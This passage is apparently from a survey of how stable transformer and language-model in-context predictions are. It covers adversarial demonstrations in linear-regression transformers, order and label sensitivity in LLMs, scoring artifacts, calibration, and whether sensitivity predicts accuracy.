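In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues search for the harmful examples that Li and colleagues left out. An attacker picks a wrong answer for a particular query and alters one or more demonstrations until the model gives that answer. The attacker can change only a limited number of demonstrations, but can change their inputs, labels or both by any amount.

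They first study a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, whose behaviour after training has an exact formula. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, derived it. For a query x, the prediction is

x·W(y_1x_1 + … + y_mx_m)/m,

where W is a matrix fixed in training. Each demonstration contributes one term to the sum, so an attacker can get any desired answer by making one term large enough. Anwar and colleagues prove that a single replaced demonstration almost always suffices. The attacker can even keep the label ordinary and change only the input, or the reverse.

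In a model trained on 40 demonstrations per prompt, W shrinks its input to 0.66 of its size. With 40 demonstrations and an ordinary input, an attacker must change the label by about 80 to move the answer by 6, roughly the typical difference between the answers of two unrelated tasks. If the attacker instead keeps an ordinary label and points the input in the same direction as the query, the input needs a length of about 18, compared with the usual 4.5. With 400 demonstrations, the required label change and input length are both ten times larger.

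There is no such formula for GPT-2-style transformers, so Anwar and colleagues use gradient descent on the demonstrations to find attacks. In an 8-layer model given 40 demonstrations, changing a single input usually brings the prediction very close to the attacker's target. Changing labels is less effective and generally requires changing several. Longer prompts make the model more robust if the attacker can change a fixed number of demonstrations, but not a fixed proportion. The averaging predictor behaves the same way, since altering a tenth of its labels can move its prediction by 0.1 at any prompt length.

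Training on attacked prompts reduces the damage considerably. Anwar and colleagues construct new attacks against the model throughout this training, altering 1 or 3 demonstrations per prompt. Models trained against attacks that alter 3 demonstrations also become much more resistant to attacks that alter 7. Adding 100,000 steps of this training to an ordinary model works about as well as using attacked prompts from the start. Accuracy on clean prompts falls moderately with training against altered labels and slightly with training against altered inputs. Resistance to one kind of attack carries over only partly to others.

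The evidence on depth is mixed. Anwar and colleagues see no consistent benefit from more layers. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) argues that more layers and longer training prompts do help, because they let the model take finer optimisation steps over the demonstrations. However, its attacks model someone steering an answer by adding factually correct statements to the context, whereas Anwar and colleagues optimise arbitrary numbers against the attacked model.

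*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends the case for adversarial training to classification. In its setting, linear transformers trained on attacked data reach the best possible robustness, which ordinary training does not achieve, but there is a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The demonstrations stay clean, so the result doesn't show whether such a model would resist a planted example.

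### Stable on average, fragile in the worst case

Li and colleagues' flipped example and Anwar and colleagues' attacks both replace a single demonstration, but the flipped example has a shrinking effect, while the attacks can produce almost any answer. Three differences account for this.

First, the K/m proof limits the length of every input and label, but the attacks have no such limit. If the attacker can make the change m times larger, dividing by m no longer protects the model.

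Direction matters as well. In 20 dimensions, the product x′·x of a random input and the query, both of typical length, is usually around 4.5 in size, but it is 20 when the two point the same way. An attacker who knows the query can therefore make the product more than four times larger without making the input longer.

Finally, Li and colleagues' condition averages over queries, but an attack needs to succeed on only one. In the one-layer model, an input aligned with one query changes the answer to a typical other query less than a quarter as much as it changes the answer to the first. An attack can therefore severely harm the answer to one person's query while the average over queries changes only modestly.

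The flipped-example test is somewhat reassuring about occasional labelling mistakes, but not about demonstrations that come from strangers, unless something limits how extreme those demonstrations can be.

### When the inputs change scale

A model can also fail when every demonstration is correct. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the matrix W compensates for the spread of the training inputs. Least squares estimates the spread from each prompt, but the one-layer model has it built into its weights. If all the inputs in a new prompt are twice as large, the average of y_ix_i is four times as large, but W stays the same. A model trained on long prompts then gives answers about four times too large, however many demonstrations it gets.

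More demonstrations make this wrong answer more stable, because each one has less influence on the average. The model can also settle on a wrong answer even without a shift. When trained on prompts of 40 demonstrations, it settles on about 66% of the correct answer as test prompts grow, because W still has the value that suited shorter prompts.

Zhang and colleagues show that the one-layer model handles other changes well. It still works with noisy labels and, given enough demonstrations, with queries from a different distribution than the demonstrations. If the true function isn't linear, the model's predictions approach those of the best linear approximation. Varying the spread of inputs during training doesn't solve the original problem, because no single fixed W works for every prompt.

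Larger transformers do better, but even a 12-layer model is sensitive to the scale of its inputs. In Garg and colleagues' tests with 40 demonstrations, its error rises from 0.0006 to 0.043 when the inputs double and to 0.58 when they triple. Rescaling the hidden weights by the same factors raises the error only to 0.0016 and 0.028. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) finds a similar pattern for prompts drawn from a mixture of linear tasks. The best method for that training distribution is less sensitive to input scale than the transformer, so the weakness comes from what the transformer learned, not from the task.

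Training on varied inputs helps these larger models. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) draws a new variance between 0 and 2 for each input coordinate in every training sequence. The resulting model handles shifted inputs better, including inputs with a variance of 4, which is outside the training range. However, the failures in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* and *The Illusion of Replacement* suggest that the model still hasn't learned a rule that works for any input.

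### How many tasks the model has seen

Garg and colleagues draw a new task for every training prompt, but they also test training on a fixed set of tasks. With 1,000 distinct weight vectors, the model learns new tasks to some extent, and with 10,000, its error is close to that of the model trained without a fixed set.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) examines how the number of training tasks affects what the model learns. With few tasks, the model behaves like a Bayesian estimator whose prior includes only those tasks. It weighs each weight vector from training by how well it fits the demonstrations, so it can't learn a new one. With a large but finite number of tasks, the model departs from this method, even though the method is optimal for the training tasks, and can learn tasks that weren't in its training.

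The Bayesian model with few tasks would probably do very well in a flipped-example test. Suppose it has ten weight vectors, and 39 of 40 demonstrations fit one of them exactly. The flipped example doesn't fit that vector, but the other nine vectors fit almost none of the remaining 39, so the prediction barely changes. On a new task, all ten vectors would be wrong, but the model's predictions might still be quite stable. A stability test on familiar tasks therefore can't show whether a model is learning from its demonstrations or selecting the closest familiar task.

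To measure how many training tasks are enough, Li and colleagues train on T tasks with unlimited data for each. They find that the error on new tasks depends on T/d², where d is the number of input dimensions. Models with 5, 10 and 20 input dimensions have nearly the same error curves when this ratio is equal and the prompts are scaled to d. For 20 dimensions, a ratio of 1 means 400 tasks, whereas an idealised method that assumes the problem is linear needs only about 3d, or 60. In a separate test with 20 training tasks in 5 dimensions, the error is larger for new tasks that lie further from the nearest training task.

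### What regression models cannot show about language models

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce a transformer that learns from its demonstrations, and that such a transformer can be fragile. They do not establish whether language models use their demonstrations in the same way, a question Garg and colleagues leave open. Anwar and colleagues warn that their results on adversarial training come from a very simple task.

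In the regression tasks, the prompt is the only source of information about w. A language model given labelled film reviews has already learned a lot about films and what "positive" means. It may use that knowledge when the labels conflict, which could make it more stable than a regression model.

The numerical results also don't carry over directly. The peak occurs where the number of demonstrations equals the number of unknowns, but no one can count the unknowns in a task like judging the tone of a review. Inputs in regression can take any value, so an attacker can make one four times its usual length. Text has no obvious equivalent, because an attacker must choose from a fixed set of tokens. We can't infer from these experiments how much damage the worst choice would do.

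Anwar and colleagues train several small transformers with the same architecture and procedure, changing only the random seed. Attacks built for one 3-layer or 6-layer model usually work on another of the same size, but they transfer less well as the models get larger. Attacks also transfer poorly between transformers and least squares, although each is vulnerable to attacks built for it. Models that agree on ordinary prompts may therefore respond quite differently to unusual ones, which is a good reason to test a language model directly before drawing conclusions about its stability.

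## How far language models' predictions move when the examples change

Three early findings on this question are hard to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues (2021) showed that GPT-3's accuracy could vary by tens of percentage points when only the order of the demonstrations changed, as Li and colleagues recall in *Order Matters*. Part of this variation came from a bias toward labels near the end of the prompt, known as recency bias, and part from a bias toward certain labels regardless of the query. Lu and colleagues (2022) found that some orders gave accuracy close to the best published results of the time, while others gave accuracy near chance. Yet when Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones, accuracy barely fell.

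Reordering correctly labeled examples could therefore hurt a model's accuracy much more than giving the examples wrong labels. Later experiments found a smaller contrast, with order typically changing accuracy by a few percentage points and systematically wrong labels having a large effect.

### Reordering the same demonstrations

*Order Matters* covers 15 models and prompts of 8 to 28 demonstrations. When the demonstrations are reordered, accuracy on 500 test questions has an average standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points, or about ten questions. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed across orders, the best of ten random orders beats the worst by about three standard deviations, or 6 percentage points.

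| Model | Spread across orders | Spread across sets of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek Distill, 1.5 billion | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.023 | 0.020 |

Li and colleagues report that larger models tend to be more stable. This holds in the Qwen2.5 family, but the largest Llama 3 model they test is the least stable of its family. They also call GPT-5-nano the model most sensitive to order, but this is true only relative to its sensitivity to the choice of demonstrations. Three other models have a larger spread across orders. Two of them are the DeepSeek Distill models, which learned from the output of a reasoning model, a language model trained to write extended reasoning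 before it answers. The spread across orders also varies by task: it is 0.027 for sorting news articles by topic and 0.014 for school mathematics problems.

These are averages over random orders, and particular arrangements can change predictions far more. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gives small models eight demonstrations of a task in which the answer is "dog" or "cat". When all eight have the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs is 0%. One correctly labelled "dog" demonstration in the last position, after seven labelled "cat", raises it to 100%, but the same demonstration in the first position has no effect, an example of recency bias.

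The difference between 2 points and 100 probably comes from label balance. The classification prompts in *Order Matters* contain two demonstrations of every class, so a strong pull toward the last label helps on some queries and hurts on others, and much of the effect cancels out in the overall accuracy. Liu's prompt has only one demonstration on the correct side, and he counts only the queries about dogs, so the effect doesn't cancel out.

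### Replacing demonstrations with other correct ones

In *Order Matters*, changing the whole set of demonstrations produces an average spread only 14% larger than changing their order. However, the sets are random draws from the same pool, and most of them probably contain about the same amount of information.

In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) test models on naming the sport associated with a country, using two pools of demonstrations. In one pool, each sport is distinctive enough to identify the intended rule, while in the other, several rules could explain the pairings. With eight demonstrations, Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy is 0.164 with the ambiguous pool and 0.559 with the identifying pool. For the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the figures are 0.202 and 0.602. These differences of about 40 points are twenty times the typical spread, although both prompts have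 the same length.

Tong and colleagues use cities to show why changing the examples can change the prediction. The pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", so the answer for the USA could be Washington or New York. Australia–Sydney and Turkey–Istanbul rule out "capital". Replacing an ambiguous pair with one of these should change the prediction substantially, and a model whose prediction barely changed would be failing to learn from the examples.

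For reasoning tasks, a demonstration can include a worked solution, called a chain of thought. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* tests whether these solutions matter by keeping each question and final answer in a geometry prompt but replacing every solution with the one from the first demonstration. This does not reduce accuracy with 16 demonstrations, but with 128, accuracy falls from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B.

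The paper treats these drops as evidence that the models learn procedures from the demonstrations. But the drops are small for a change that makes 127 of 128 solutions irrelevant to their questions. Even with this change, going from 16 to 128 demonstrations gives the smaller model 87% of its usual gain and the larger model about half. It is plausible that the models, or at least the larger one, learn something from the solutions, but their low sensitivity to the change seems to come mostly from their existing ability to do geometry.

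### Changing the labels

The finding that random labels barely reduce accuracy doesn't hold for every task. In a version of Liu's experiment with four possible animals, random labels reduce accuracy from 78–92% to 45–73% across three models. That is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the models keep some knowledge of the task.

Systematically flipping the labels, for example by marking every negative review "positive", makes the examples contradict the words' usual meanings. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), smaller models rely mainly on the meanings they learned in training and often disregard the flips. Like the constant predictor's, their predictions look stable in this test because they depend little on the examples' labels.

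In Liu's main experiment, all eight demonstrations have the same label, which is the opposite of the correct answer to the query. The experiment uses six base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. The results below are for the dog-or-cat task.

| Model | Accuracy with balanced labels | Accuracy with eight identical labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53% | 0% |
| Pythia-1B | 56% | 0% |
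| Llama-3.2-1B | 51% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 0% |

Three of the models score within 6 points of the 50% expected from guessing even with balanced labels. Their collapse is better described as a strong push toward one answer than as the loss of a skill. Liu reports 90–100% accuracy for Pythia, Llama and Qwen3-8B with no demonstrations, so the task itself is easy. The result extends to three other tasks, on sentiment, temperature and size, with gaps of 84 to 100 points between balanced and identical labels in the three models tested.

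Some of this shift is reasonable. Eight "cat" labels fit the rule "always answer cat", and a single "dog" label refutes it. Qwen3-8B behaves much like this. Its accuracy is 42% when seven labels are "cat" and 0% when all eight are. Liu accepts that a Bayesian learner could make the same jump.

Liu uses nonsense labels to argue against the Bayesian explanation. When the eight demonstrations use a mixture of five words such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer, "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would find such labels uninformative and return to the sensible answer. But a learner could reasonably infer from these labels that the next one will also be a nonsense word, even if it can't tell which. In the earlier prompt about cooking and films, the user wants the answer confined to "foo" and "bar".

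Liu also concludes that models treat the demonstrated labels as the only possible answers. In his own data, the labels strongly affect the answer, but the effect varies by model and appears weaker when the labels are ordinary words. When he removes "dog" from the demonstrations in the four-animal task, leaving only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Qwen3-8B's probability for "dog" on descriptions of dogs drops from 0.82 to 0.41. Qwen3-8B still answers correctly 46% of the time, while Pythia-1B almost never does.

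To locate the effect inside Pythia-1B, Liu copies attention outputs from a run with correct labels into a run with identical labels, in 3 of the model's 16 layers. The probability of "dog" rises from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 with correct labels. Attention therefore carries most of the influence, as the stability proofs assume. In Llama-3.2-1B with identical labels, a method that converts intermediate layers' vectors into answers finds the correct one nearly 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, but 0% by layer 14. Liu interprets this as late layers overriding an answer the model had already computed. However, accuracy also falls to 49% with balanced labels, so identical labels cannot explain the whole decline.

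It is unclear how much of this applies to the assistants people use. The largest model in the study has 8 billion parameters. Two instruction-tuned models show gaps of 52 to 87 points when prompted in plain text. Putting the prompt in the chat format reduces the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reverses its direction for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Consistent and varying mismatches

A prompt can also contain correct answers under a misleading description of the task. Tong and colleagues give Qwen3-235B-A22B between 1 and 50 examples of three-digit addition, followed by a query whose answer is 1345. In one condition, every example has a plus sign. In another, every example has a multiplication sign, though its answer is still the sum. In the third, the sign varies at random among multiplication, division and subtraction. The researchers measure how much the log-probability of each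 correct digit changes as they add examples.

The changes in predictions stay near zero throughout when the demonstrations use plus signs. They are large at first with the multiplication sign, then shrink as the demonstrations make it clear that the task is addition. They remain irregular when the signs vary, with large spikes even in long prompts. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same pattern, with larger changes.

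The theorem behind this contrast treats the model as a Bayesian learner choosing among tasks from its training. Let t* be the intended task and t a competitor. After N demonstrations, the log of the odds in favour of t is

B + R − (e_1 + … + e_N),

where B covers the prior odds and the query, R is the support that the instruction gives to t, and e_n is the support that demonstration n gives to t*. Here the operator sign plays the part of the instruction. If the demonstrations supply a units of evidence each on average, the odds in favour of the wrong task are roughly e^(B + R − aN). One misleading instruction adds a fixed R, but the evidence against it keeps growing, so the odds eventually shrink exponentially.

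If B is 0, R is 6 and a is 0.5, the two tasks are equally likely after 12 demonstrations, and after 50 the odds in favour of the wrong one are about 6 in a billion. If each demonstration instead has its own misleading instruction, which adds 0.6 on average to the log-odds of the wrong task, those log-odds grow by a net 0.1 per demonstration, and after 50 the odds favour the wrong task by 148 to 1. If each instruction adds only 0.3, the odds still shift towards the correct task, but more slowly. Learning is therefore still possible when the instructions vary, but more demonstrations are no longer guaranteed to be enough.

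The theorem assumes that whoever wrote the prompt chose the multiplication sign once and copied it, so fifty signs count as one piece of evidence. Much depends on whether the model counts them this way or as fifty pieces. Tong and colleagues test whether a transformer can learn this distinction by training a two-layer model on artificial prompts in which groups of instructions are copies. The model's predictions shift with the number of distinct instructions but not detectably with the number of copies. Each additional distinct instruction shifts them by only about 0.0003 on a log scale, although a single one is designed to carry about 1.3 units of evidence. The direction of the shift supports the assumption, but a shift this small suggests that the model makes very little use of it.

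If an instruction never occurred with the intended task in training, its probability under t* is zero, which makes R infinite. Tong and colleagues avoid this by extending the score smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, and they acknowledge that the training data do not determine the extended value. A second error term covers the gap between this idealised learner and the real model. The exponential rate holds for the idealised learner, and for a real model only if that gap is small.

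The addition test is consistent with the theory but checks it only narrowly. It uses a single query, its results appear only as plots, and it measures the effect of adding a demonstration rather than replacing one. The changes may also shrink partly because the model grows more confident, since the log-probability of a digit with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.11.

### Whether longer prompts are more stable

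Agarwal et al. (2024) and Bertsch et al. (2024) studied prompts with hundreds of demonstrations. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* credits them with showing that such prompts can compete with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. It also cites Bertsch et al. for finding that order matters less with more demonstrations, at least on classification and simple question answering.

In a large set of experiments, De Wynter (2025), *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, also found that as the number of examples grows, accuracy stops depending on the choice of examples, the model or the wording of the prompt. De Wynter nevertheless concludes that in-context learning has a limited ability to generalise. Models pick up regularities in the prompt, which makes them sensitive to changes in the distribution of the data, especially with chain-of-thought prompts.

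Although a longer prompt dilutes an isolated error, it can reinforce a systematic one. Liu finds that Pythia-1B's accuracy is still 0% when the prompt has 16 identical labels instead of 8, compared with 65% with balanced labels. The Bayesian picture would predict this, because the eight additional "cat" labels are more evidence for the same wrong rule.

The evidence is more mixed for reasoning tasks. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports that the spread across five shuffles of the same demonstrations grows as demonstrations are added, both for reasoning models and for others. Repeating the experiment with newly sampled demonstrations gives less regular results. For Qwen2.5-14B on geometry, the standard deviation rises from 0.8 points at 16 demonstrations to 1.6 at 90. For Qwen3-14B on number theory, it is 0.9 at 16 and 0.8 at 128. Llama-3.1-8B has a spread of 3.6 points at 16, 8.1 at 32 and 6.3 at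 90.

The apparent doubling of the standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.6 could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only five orders. For normally distributed results, a standard deviation calculated from five values has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the two intervals overlap widely.

The same paper also constructs orders deliberately, and these results point the other way. It uses an embedding model, which turns each demonstration into a vector, so that an ordered list becomes a path through space. One method looks for a path with gentle turns between nearby demonstrations, and the other for a path with sharp turns. Here is the advantage of the smooth order over the abrupt one, in percentage points of accuracy:

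| Model and task | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 7.7 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Both reasoning models remain sensitive to order. The average advantage more than halves between 16 and 128 demonstrations, although it grows in two of the four rows. These results compare two selected orders, so they don't measure the spread across random orders. Still, the claim that reasoning tasks become steadily more sensitive to order as prompts get longer seems too strong.

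### How much of the movement comes from scoring

Some apparent sensitivity may come from how answers are scored. A scoring program that looks for "(B)" will mark "the second option" wrong even when it is correct. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) test seven models on questions from six benchmarks, with the instructions worded in 12 ways. They score the answers with conventional methods, where available, and again with a judge, a second language model that compares each answer with the correct one.

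On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranges from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Scoring with the judge reduces the standard deviation to 0.005, which removes 98% of the apparent effect. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 with the judge, but this is inconsistent with the standard deviation, since 12 values with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 0.03. A range of 0.017 would fit.) The judge also raises the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different wordings from 0.30 to 0.92.

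The reduction depends heavily on how bad the original scoring was. On mathematics problems, where the conventional program recognises equivalent expressions, both methods measure little sensitivity. The judge can also introduce variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a standard deviation of 0.020 on ARC-Challenge when it judges its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judges them.

Hua and colleagues then have people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. In 73% of cases overall, the model's answers are either correct under all 12 wordings or incorrect under all 12. In the other 27%, the wording decides whether the model is right, though Hua and colleagues take the result as evidence that wording has minimal impact. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the wording decides this for 48%. Random sampling cannot explain the changes, because the models always choose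 their most probable next token. Accuracy stays stable mostly because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

The comparison above covers the wording of instructions and leaves out demonstrations. Demonstrations show the model what form an answer should take, so including them should make format mismatches less of a problem. *Order Matters* scores its mathematics answers by exact match or within a numerical tolerance, which may still miss a few correct answers, but its spread of 0.02 leaves much less for better scoring to remove than a spread of 0.28.

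The objection is even weaker against Liu's results. He compares the model's probabilities for "dog" and "cat", which is one of the methods Hua and colleagues criticise. But in his four-animal test with identical labels, the models put at least 83% of their probability on the demonstrated label and less than 5% on the correct one, so a judge would also mark the answer wrong. A change in scoring also doesn't obviously explain why a prompt with identifying demonstrations outperforms an ambiguous one by 40 points.

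### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues' calibration method estimates how much a prompt favours each label before the model sees a real query. The user replaces the query with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability p(y | N/A) of each label y. The calibrated probability for a real query x is then

p(y | x) / p(y | N/A),

rescaled so that the labels' probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "bar" a probability of 0.6 and "foo" 0.4 for a sentence about rice, but gives them 0.8 and 0.2 for "N/A". The ratios are 0.75 and 2, so the calibrated probability of "foo" is 0.73 and the answer changes from wrong to right.

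Calibration works when the prompt multiplies a label's odds by the same factor for every query. It can't recover information that the prompt has suppressed. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for both a description of a dog and "N/A", dividing the first set of probabilities by the second gives 1 for both labels, and calibration returns a tie. Liu finds that calibration removes the bias in an arithmetic task, but in the dog-or-cat task it leaves a gap of 40 points between prompts with balanced labels and prompts with identical labels. He adds that a closely related correction gives worse results with nonsense labels. "Foo" has a probability near zero after "N/A", so dividing by that probability inflates the label's score.

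### Choosing an order or averaging over several

To reduce order effects, *Order Matters* tries up to 128 orders of the examples on a separate set of labelled questions and keeps the best. On classification tasks, the order chosen from 16 to 32 candidates reaches over 98% of the accuracy of the order that does best on the test questions. On generation tasks, an order chosen from 64 to 100 candidates reaches over 95%. About 250 labelled questions are enough to make the choice.

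Those percentages overstate the benefit, because an average order is already close to the oracle. If accuracy averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 128 orders should reach about 0.85, so the average order has 94% of the oracle's accuracy without any search. The selected orders also fail to transfer, since the best order for one set of mathematics problems does no better than a random order on another.

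Arranging demonstrations along a smooth path requires no labelled questions. With 64 geometry demonstrations, this ordering raises GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75.4% in the original order to 80.8%, the largest gain that *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports. With 128, the gain is only 0.2 points, and with 16 number theory demonstrations, Qwen3-14B loses about a point.

Averaging the model's probabilities over several orders of the demonstrations removes the need to find a good order. If the probability of "foo" has a standard deviation of 0.10 across random orders, an average over four independent orders has a standard deviation of 0.05, and an average over sixteen has 0.025. Each order requires a separate run of the model. Averaging over every possible order would remove the dependence on order, but with eight demonstrations this would take 40,320 runs.

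For any query, averaging the predicted probability over all orders of the examples reduces squared error by the variance between orders, compared with the average squared error of single orders. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the reduction is 0.01. Averaging is not guaranteed to improve accuracy, because if most orders favour the wrong answer, the averaged prediction will usually be wrong, even if some orders give the right one.

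Liu's experiment used one "dog" label among seven "cat" labels. A random order puts the "dog" demonstration last only one time in eight, so an average over orders would probably reflect mainly those in which it has less influence. Liu instead recommends always ending the prompt with a correctly labelled demonstration that differs from the rest. However, his test counts only descriptions of dogs, so a model that answered "dog" every time would also score 100%.

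## Whether less sensitive predictions are more accurate

If a model labels the same sentence "foo" under one order of the demonstrations and "bar" under another, at least one of the answers is wrong. If there are two possible labels and the model gives each in half of the prompts, it is right in exactly half of them, whichever label is correct. A model can also give the same wrong answer under every prompt, so the value of sensitivity as a warning depends on how many of the model's errors change with the prompt.

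### Sensitivity as a warning sign

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, tested whether less sensitive predictions are more accurate. They used two small models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, on ten classification datasets with four demonstrations per prompt. They defined the sensitivity of a prediction as the share of altered prompts that change the predicted label. They altered prompts in three ways: using a different human-written instruction for the same task, automatically paraphrasing the instruction or deleting words from it, and reordering the demonstrations. They never replaced or relabeled a demonstration, so most of their changes did not affect the evidence about the task.

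Label bias complicates the measurement, because a model that strongly prefers one label looks stable. Chen and colleagues correct for this by grouping the model's output probabilities on 1,000 unlabelled inputs into clusters and matching each cluster to a label. Averaged over the datasets, reordering the examples changes GPT-J's answer 18% of the time before the correction and 32% after, although the rate falls on a few datasets.

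After the correction, sensitive predictions are less likely to be right. The average correlation between sensitivity to order and accuracy is −0.40 for GPT-J and −0.35 for GPT-Neo, and the correlations for changed instructions lie between −0.28 and −0.39. At −0.40, sensitivity accounts for 16% of the variation in correctness. Part of the correlation follows from the arithmetic above, since an answer that keeps changing can't be reliably right. The correlation also depends heavily on the task. For GPT-J's sensitivity to order, it is −0.82 on DBPedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries by topic, and −0.09 on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset.

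Chen and colleagues then let the model abstain on its most sensitive predictions. They measure the average F1 (a measure of accuracy that balances false positives against misses) as the share of answered queries varies. Abstaining based on sensitivity to human-written instructions scores higher than abstaining based on the model's own probabilities, by 4.1 points for GPT-J and 5.0 for GPT-Neo. With sensitivity to order, the gains are 3.0 and 1.4 points. On WikiQA, however, GPT-J's correlation for human-written instructions is 0.04, and abstaining based on that sensitivity scores 37.7, slightly below the 39.7 for probabilities.

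Sensitivity therefore provides some information that the model's confidence does not, but measuring it requires running several prompts per query. Both models date from 2021, and these gains may differ in size for current models.

### Agreement that comes from a shared bias

In an invented example, the label "foo" means cooking and "bar" means films. A model answers each query with the same demonstrations in five different orders.

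| Query | Correct label | Answers under five orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The onions browned in butter | foo | foo, foo, foo, foo, foo | Stable and right |
| A feast of a film, seasoned with wit | bar | foo, foo, foo, foo, foo | Stable and wrong |
| The kitchen scenes drag | bar | bar, bar, foo, bar, foo | Unstable, majority right |
| Roll the pastry, then cut | foo | bar, foo, bar, bar, foo | Unstable, majority wrong |

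A majority vote gets two of the four queries right. If the model abstains unless at least four orders agree, it answers only the onion and feast queries and gets one right, so accuracy stays at 50%.

The feast query fails because the model relies too much on food words, and reordering the demonstrations doesn't change this. All five prompts use the same model and the same demonstrations, so their errors are not independent. If they were independent, and each order had a 30% chance of error, all five answers would be wrong only 0.24% of the time, and agreement would be strong evidence that the answer was correct. Adding a film review that contains food words to the demonstrations would test for this bias.

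On WikiQA, GPT-J's answers are initially stable mostly because the model is biased toward one label. Before the correction for label bias, none of Chen and colleagues' three kinds of change alters its answers more than about 1% of the time. After the correction, they alter its answers 16% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of change.

Newer models also make stable errors. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each test query with 1,000 random sets of demonstrations. In SST-2, one of the datasets used, the model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. Because there are only two labels, a query that almost always fails almost always gets the same wrong answer.

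| Share of random sets that give the right answer | Llama 3-8B: share of queries | Average success | Qwen2.5-7B: share of queries | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 94.0% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 99.6% |
| 30% to 75% | 0.7% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 53.3% |
| 10% to 30% | 0.0% | 19.1% | 1.9% | 21.7% |
| Below 10% | 5.3% | 7.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% |

We can work out from these figures where the errors come from. The queries in the bottom row account for about 86% of Llama's errors and 58% of Qwen's. An unstable answer is still a bad sign, because Llama is right about half the time on its unstable queries and about 95% of the time on the rest. But there are so few unstable queries that abstaining on all of them would leave most of Llama's errors in place. (Some of the stable errors may be sentences that the dataset itself labels questionably.)

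### When a prediction ought to move

Predictions should be insensitive only to changes that carry no information about the task, such as reordering independent examples or adding a sentence on an unrelated subject. The answer should change when the prompt gains evidence for a different rule, as when the pair Australia–Sydney rules out "capital", or when the labels consistently follow a new convention. One odd label among forty should lower the model's confidence slightly. Order can also be evidence, for instance when later entries correct earlier ones.

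A score that mixes these cases would reward a predictor that always answers 0.5. Flipped labels show the problem. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models from five families 16 demonstrations per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. They scored the answers against the labels' usual meanings, so a model that fully learned the flipped rule would fall to 0% accuracy, while the accuracy of a model that ignored the labels would not change.

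When every label in the prompt was flipped, the accuracy of most of the smaller models barely changed. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped labels 77.5% of the time. The smaller models' stability would help if the user had mislabelled the examples by mistake. But if the user had redefined the labels on purpose, the smaller models would get most answers wrong, and the most sensitive model would be the most accurate. The change in accuracy is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which model is better.

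Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override familiar meanings emerges with scale, but their evidence does not fully support this. With flipped labels, the accuracy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. They count it as a "small" model because it behaves like one, which makes the claim partly circular. Training also matters. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, while that of Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, never fell below guessing. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", however, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6%. Instruction tuning made the model better at learning from labels without a prior meaning and less likely to follow labels that contradicted one.

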